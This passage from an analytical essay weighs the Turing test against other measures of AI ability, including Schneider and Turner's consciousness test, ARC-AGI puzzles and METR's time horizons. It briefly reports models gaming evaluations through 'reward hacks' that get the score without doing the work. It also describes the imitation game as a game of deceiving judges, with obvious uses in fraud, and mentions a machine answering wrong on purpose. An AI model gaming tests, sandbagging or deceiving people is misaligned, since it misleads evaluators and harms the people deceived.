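Mimicry weakens evidence of sapience less than it weakens evidence of sentience. During training, developers can check a model's proof and reward it if it is correct, but they have no similar way to check whether its report of pain is true. Schwitzgebel accepts that rewards for correct answers take newer models somewhat beyond mimicry, although he still thinks scepticism about their consciousness is warranted. A contestant that keeps giving good answers to new objections also has a real skill, regardless of what, if anything, it feels.

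Birch and his colleagues have tried to avoid relying on models' descriptions of themselves. Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* describes how they adapted an experiment in which researchers measured how strong an electric shock it took to make hermit crabs abandon their shells. The language models played a text game in which they could score more points by accepting a stated amount of pain. Some gave up points to avoid the pain, but they could have learned to do this from text about people who avoid pain. Birch says nobody has a comprehensive test for AI sentience yet.

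### Schneider and Turner's test

In 2017, Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a way round the problem in the Scientific American article *Is Anyone Home?*. They noted that nearly all adults easily understand stories about ghosts, life after death or two people who swap bodies. They think this is because people know first-hand what it is like to have experiences, so a machine that had never had any should find such ideas very hard to grasp.

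The AI Consciousness Test asks a machine increasingly difficult questions about consciousness and the self. At the simplest level, the tester asks whether the machine thinks of itself as anything more than its physical self. Later questions cover body swaps and the afterlife, then philosophical problems about consciousness. At the hardest level, the tester looks for signs that the machine comes up with such ideas without human help.

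In Schneider and Turner's test, the tester has to keep the machine "boxed in", with no internet access and no information about consciousness or neuroscience, so that it cannot copy human answers. Unlike a contestant in Turing's game, the machine need not seem human. Schneider and Turner treat a pass as sufficient evidence of consciousness but not a necessary one, since an infant is conscious and would fail.

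Today's chatbots do not meet the condition about training. Filtering their training text to meet it would be extremely difficult, because novels, letters and everyday conversations are full of remarks about how things feel. GPT-4.5 was trained on such text, which prepared it to chat with judges in San Diego but also disqualifies it from this test.

Even a specially built machine would have to know enough to understand the questions but not enough to fake the answers. In *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, Udell and Schwitzgebel say that such a machine, if not conscious, should be able to discuss a film about people who swap jobs but struggle to discuss *Freaky Friday*, in which a mother and daughter swap bodies. One of Schneider's sample questions is whether the machine could survive the permanent deletion of its program. To answer, it must know what survival means and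 have words for reactions such as sadness. A clever machine may be able to work out the expected reply from that knowledge.

Udell and Schwitzgebel's main objection is that the test has an "audience problem". People who already trust a machine's outward behaviour don't need the test. Those who want it worry that a machine made of the wrong material, or running the wrong kind of program, could talk convincingly about consciousness without being conscious. If a machine passes, some mechanical process must have produced its answers, perhaps by linking deletion with death and death with sadness. These sceptics will have the same worry about that process, so the pass should not reassure most of them.

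In his own *Is Anyone Home?*, Bishop (2018) also questions whether passing is sufficient and doubts more generally that computation can produce consciousness. Udell and Schwitzgebel still see value in asking the questions and then examining how the machine produced its answers. Schneider herself recommends using several tests together.

A boxed machine could also seem sapient but do badly on this test. It might discuss the job-swapping film intelligently, withdraw a weak argument and admit what it did not know, but fail to understand the body swap. The tester would then have some evidence that the machine reasons well but no evidence that it feels anything.

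## The case that the test measures purposive programmes only coarsely

A Turing test may distinguish only between programs that differ greatly in how well they pursue goals. Purpose is easier to observe than feeling, because a program that pursues a goal changes what it does when it goes off course. Researchers might therefore hope to use the test to measure this skill, even if it cannot settle what a program understands or feels. But critics can object that even if the skill helps a program win, other things help just as much, which would make small differences in the skill hard to detect from the score.

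### What makes behaviour purposive

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined purpose in a way that covers both animals and machines. They call behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as aimed at a goal, a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A torpedo that seeks its target qualifies. A clock does not, even though its maker had a purpose, because it is not moving towards any particular final state. A gun does not qualify either, because someone can fire it at random.

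The torpedo steers by negative feedback. It uses signals from the target to measure how far off course it is, and the size of the error controls what it does next. A badly adjusted machine will overcorrect. If it swings too far while chasing a moving light, it will swing back even further and eventually miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

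They also ranked purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it takes. An amoeba only follows a source, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting the paths of both the target and the stone, and shooting with a bow takes a still higher order of prediction. They hoped this ranking would help researchers devise increasingly complex tests of behaviour, which is close to what people later wanted from the Turing test.

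Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that the phrase "may be interpreted" in their definition of purposeful behavior is vague. The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked their paper, and Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to object to almost everything in it. The definition is still clear enough to apply to a conversation.

### The imitation game as a purposive task

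In the imitation game, the machine's goal is to convince the judge that it is human. Jones, quoted in Dolan's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026), calls the test "a game about lying for the models". The verdict comes only at the end, so the machine has to rely on indirect signs of how it is doing, such as the judge repeating a question or asking whether it is a machine. To play well, it must keep the same aim throughout and change its approach when the judge becomes suspicious. It also helps to predict how the judge will react, as when Turing's imaginary machine gets a sum wrong on purpose.

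ELIZA plays without pursuing this goal, since it applies the same rules whether the judge is chatting or accusing it of being a machine. It is more like the clock than the torpedo. A language model receives the whole conversation each time it replies and can adjust to the judge, but the San Diego experiments did not measure how much GPT-4.5 did so. A model playing a character who is brief and slangy with everyone might fool most judges without adjusting to them, as a well-aimed gun can hit its target without feedback.

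GPT-4.5's win rate without the persona prompt better shows how well it pursued the goal by itself than its win rate with the prompt, because the prompt provided much of the direction. In Finland, ChatGPT 5.2 chose its own character, which is a purposive act, but it chose before the game and without any signals from a judge.

### The argument step by step

The argument that the test is coarse has four steps:

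1. A program that is better at pursuing goals will score higher, other things being equal.
2. Its style, its prompt and the choice of judges also affect its score.
3. Once judges cannot tell the program from a person, more skill no longer raises the score.
4. The score therefore separates only programs that are far apart.

The first step is true of only one goal, seeming human. A Turing test measures skill at that goal, and it reflects skill at other goals only where they draw on the same abilities. SHRDLU and Deep Blue both pursued their goals well but would lose the imitation game to almost any chatbot. Staying in character and keeping track of a conversation probably draw on abilities with wider uses, but no experiment described so far varied a program's skill at pursuing goals while keeping its style the same.

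The second step has much better support. ELIZA and GPT-4o scored within two points of each other, though they were built nearly sixty years apart. Given the number of games Jones and Bergen report, GPT-4o's true lead is unlikely to have been more than 9 points. But GPT-4o had no persona prompt here, and it had done far better with one in a two-party test. The tie with ELIZA is therefore evidence that scores depend heavily on the prompt, and doesn't show that the test can't distinguish the two programs.

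Keeping the prompt and the judges the same would help, but one prompt can still suit some models better than others.

The obvious evidence for the third step comes from the fifteen-minute games, in which GPT-5 finished less than 4 points ahead of LLaMa-3.1, a model about a year older. Saturation could explain the small gap, but so could chance, because the margin of error on the gap is about 11 points. GPT-4.5's 73% also shows that scores can rise above 50%, although extra skill at mathematics or planning might not help a program score higher still.

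The conclusion in the fourth step does not quite follow, and the results contradict it. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 scored 17 points higher than LLaMa over about 250 games each, and the margin of error on that gap is about 8 points. The test therefore separated two models released only seven months apart. It failed to separate ELIZA from GPT-4o run without a persona.

The Turing test is therefore worse than coarse. A coarse measure would only miss small differences between programs, but this test can put programs in the wrong order, or at least in an order that has little to do with their abilities. More games would not solve this problem. With 10,000 games per program, a researcher could detect a difference of about 1.4 points, but would still not know whether it came from the model or from the prompt, which can change the result by 37 points.

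### Puzzles with right answers

Scores on tests with fixed answers have changed greatly since the first San Diego pass in March 2025. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule connecting the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. A judge making small talk with both models would have little chance of noticing this difference.

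These puzzles have correct answers, so a model gains nothing by seeming human or hiding what it can do. But they cover only one kind of reasoning, and after eighteen months models score so high on ARC-AGI-2 that it has almost no room left to measure further progress. Scores on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, have risen even faster, from under 1% for frontier models at its launch in March 2026 to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

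That perfect score came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so the adapted one raised its score by about 30 points, nearly as much as the persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's in San Diego. Researchers who replace conversation with puzzles still have to decide how much help to give the model.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, comes closer to measuring purposive behaviour. It introduced the "50% time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is expected to complete half the time. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of this form:

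chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a long task must be a single coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This is feedback in the 1943 sense, and a model has to keep using it throughout a task that would take a person hours.

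Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these time horizons:

| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |

GPT-5's time horizon is 45 times as long as GPT-4's. In San Diego, judges took GPT-4 for a person in 54% of two-party games, and GPT-5 won 59% of its three-party games. The formats differ too much to compare the scores directly, but nobody could guess from them that the time horizon had grown so much.

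METR is also running out of tasks hard enough to measure the strongest models. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 hours to 66 hours. Lee explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and others it cannot, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Cotra, who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that it is now very hard to tell different levels of ability apart. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even an expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

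METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warn in the paper's full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that take judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are more relevant to sapience than the time horizons are, because sapience includes judging well.

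### What the time horizon leaves out

A 50% success rate is a low standard for work that people have to rely on. Marcus makes this complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and adds that METR's chart covers only software tasks. He points out that METR's tasks could still measure further progress if models had to succeed 80% or 95% of the time. METR does publish 80% time horizons, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate. It says that measuring 99% reliability would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

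The figure also leaves out variation between tasks of similar length. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A time horizon of a few hours therefore does not mean a model has an even chance on every task of that length.

Real work seems to be harder than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Yet METR had estimated in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% success rate on 12-hour tasks.

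The two sets of tasks differ, and METR acknowledges that agents do worse on messier work. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. This is a reasonable objection to the extrapolations. But success on the two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled in seven months, so OpenAI's figures show rapid progress, as METR's do, even if the two differ on the level reached.

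Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the measure. He stresses limitations that METR itself lists. Software scores every task, so the tasks call for few value judgements. No task requires working with or against anyone else, and few punish mistakes. These are serious gaps, but Witkin's verdict is too harsh. A model that can do the equivalent of a working day's debugging has shown that it can pursue one goal through many setbacks, even if nobody was trying to stop it.

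### Tests that developers can prepare for

Once a test is well known, developers may build systems specifically to pass it. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, applied this argument to the Turing test. He imagines a school inspector who asks pupils about the French Revolution, prime numbers and Mozart, and gets excellent answers. The inspector then learns that the principal expected these questions and had the pupils study nothing else for three years. The pupils have clearly learned something, but their answers are no longer good evidence of an all-round education.

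Armstrong contrasted this with a machine built to track rats across a city. If nobody had heard of the Turing test and the rat-catcher passed it, that would be impressive, because its makers had not been trying to pass. But nearly everyone has heard of the test, so he expected the first machines that passed to be designed to do so. He recommended varied tests that developers have not seen, and suggested asking a machine to do something outside its speciality, such as calculus for a chatbot.

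Dennett's point that no contestant can prepare for everything is a weak defence of the test when judges mostly make small talk. Developers can prepare for small talk, as the Loebner Prize entrants did.

Language models only partly fit Armstrong's prediction. GPT-4.5 is a general-purpose model and to that extent resembles the rat-catcher, but Jones and Bergen prepared it for the test by trying several prompts in practice games to choose its persona. Its pass is therefore better evidence of general ability than Eugene Goostman's, but weaker evidence than a pass without the persona would have been.

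Other measures face the same pressure. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to outdo each other's time horizons. METR keeps some of its tasks private and checks successful runs for "reward hacks", in which a model gets the score without doing the work. Training for long software tasks at least produces a model that can do them, which many people want. Fewer people want what training for the imitation game produces, a model that is good at passing for a person and has obvious uses in fraud.

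### Proposals for a finer scale

Hassan Masum, Steffen Christensen and Franz Oppacher proposed the Turing Ratio in the early 2000s because the Turing test is of little use for programs that perform far below or far above the human level. In its simplest form, it compares a program with people on a chosen task:

Turing Ratio = program's performance ÷ human performance

A ratio of 1 means that the program matches people, and higher values can show progress beyond human performance. For example, Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in 1997, a ratio of 1.4. This comparison does not require the program to play badly or pass as human.

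One could also divide the machine's wins by its losses, which would give GPT-4.5 with its persona a ratio of 2.7 and ELIZA 0.3. This ratio has no ceiling, but it contains exactly the same information as the win rate and depends just as much on the prompt. It also becomes unstable at high win rates, where going from 98 to 99 wins in 100 games raises it from 49 to 99.

The idea is more useful for tasks where people agree on what counts as doing well. Masum and colleagues also wanted to measure breadth, the range of tasks a program can handle. A profile of ratios for many tasks would show that Deep Blue was superhuman at chess and useless at conversation. Combining the ratios into one number for sapience would require someone to decide how much each task matters, which can't be derived from a formula.

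Another proposal, by Daniel Hromada in *Revisiting Turing and his Test* (Müller and Ayesh, 2012), keeps the conversation but labels each pass with the age and sex of the judges and human contestants. A program labelled F21TT18M has fooled a large enough group of 21-year-old women who compared it with 18-year-old men. Hromada also suggested separate tests for different kinds of intelligence, including a video test in which a judge tries to tell an artificial baby from a real one-year-old.

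This would help tell weak programs apart, since they all score close to zero against adults. It would also remove one of Goostman's advantages, because a program posing as a 13-year-old would have to compete with a real one. But machines do not acquire abilities in the same order as children. A language model can discuss philosophy and still fail at something a toddler does easily, so a pass against a ten-year-old would not mean it had all of a ten-year-old's abilities.

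Harnad's Total Turing Test instead widens the task by requiring a robot to act as well as converse. It would directly test many of the behaviours that interested Rosenblueth and colleagues, such as carrying a glass of water to one's mouth, so a robot that described this action perfectly but spilled the water would fail.

The Total Turing Test is a better test of purposive behaviour, but no finer. ELIZA and GPT-4.5 would both fail it for lack of a body, although they differ enormously. It would also be hard to standardise. Müller and Ayesh point out that intelligence involves acting successfully in surroundings that the designers could not fully predict, and that tests become harder to build as those surroundings become more complex. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* describes a related "embodied Turing test", which compares a machine's physical skills with those of its living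 counterparts. If these include animals, the test would have levels below the human one, since a robot could match an insect or a mouse first.

### What the Turing test still offers

Most of the alternatives are fixed sets of problems. Jones and Bergen argue that good results on such problems may come from memorisation or shortcuts, which a judge's follow-up questions can expose. The imitation game also includes another agent and a human verdict, which METR's tasks lack. A machine contestant has to pursue its goal against someone who is trying to see through it, and plenty of purposive behaviour, from negotiation to fraud, involves this kind of opposition.

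Jones and Bergen think the test fundamentally measures "substitutability", or whether a system can take a person's place without the other party noticing. A win rate measures this directly. It matters to anyone who employs people for short text conversations, and to anyone a stranger might try to deceive online. The result applies only to conversations like those in the test, so an hour with a close friend would require a separate experiment.

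A single threshold can be enough for such decisions. Judges in earlier three-party tests nearly always identified the language model, but in San Diego they usually mistook GPT-4.5 with its persona for the human. After that change, a bank that relies on its staff to recognise bots in text chats would need another safeguard, whether the latest model scored 59% or 73%.
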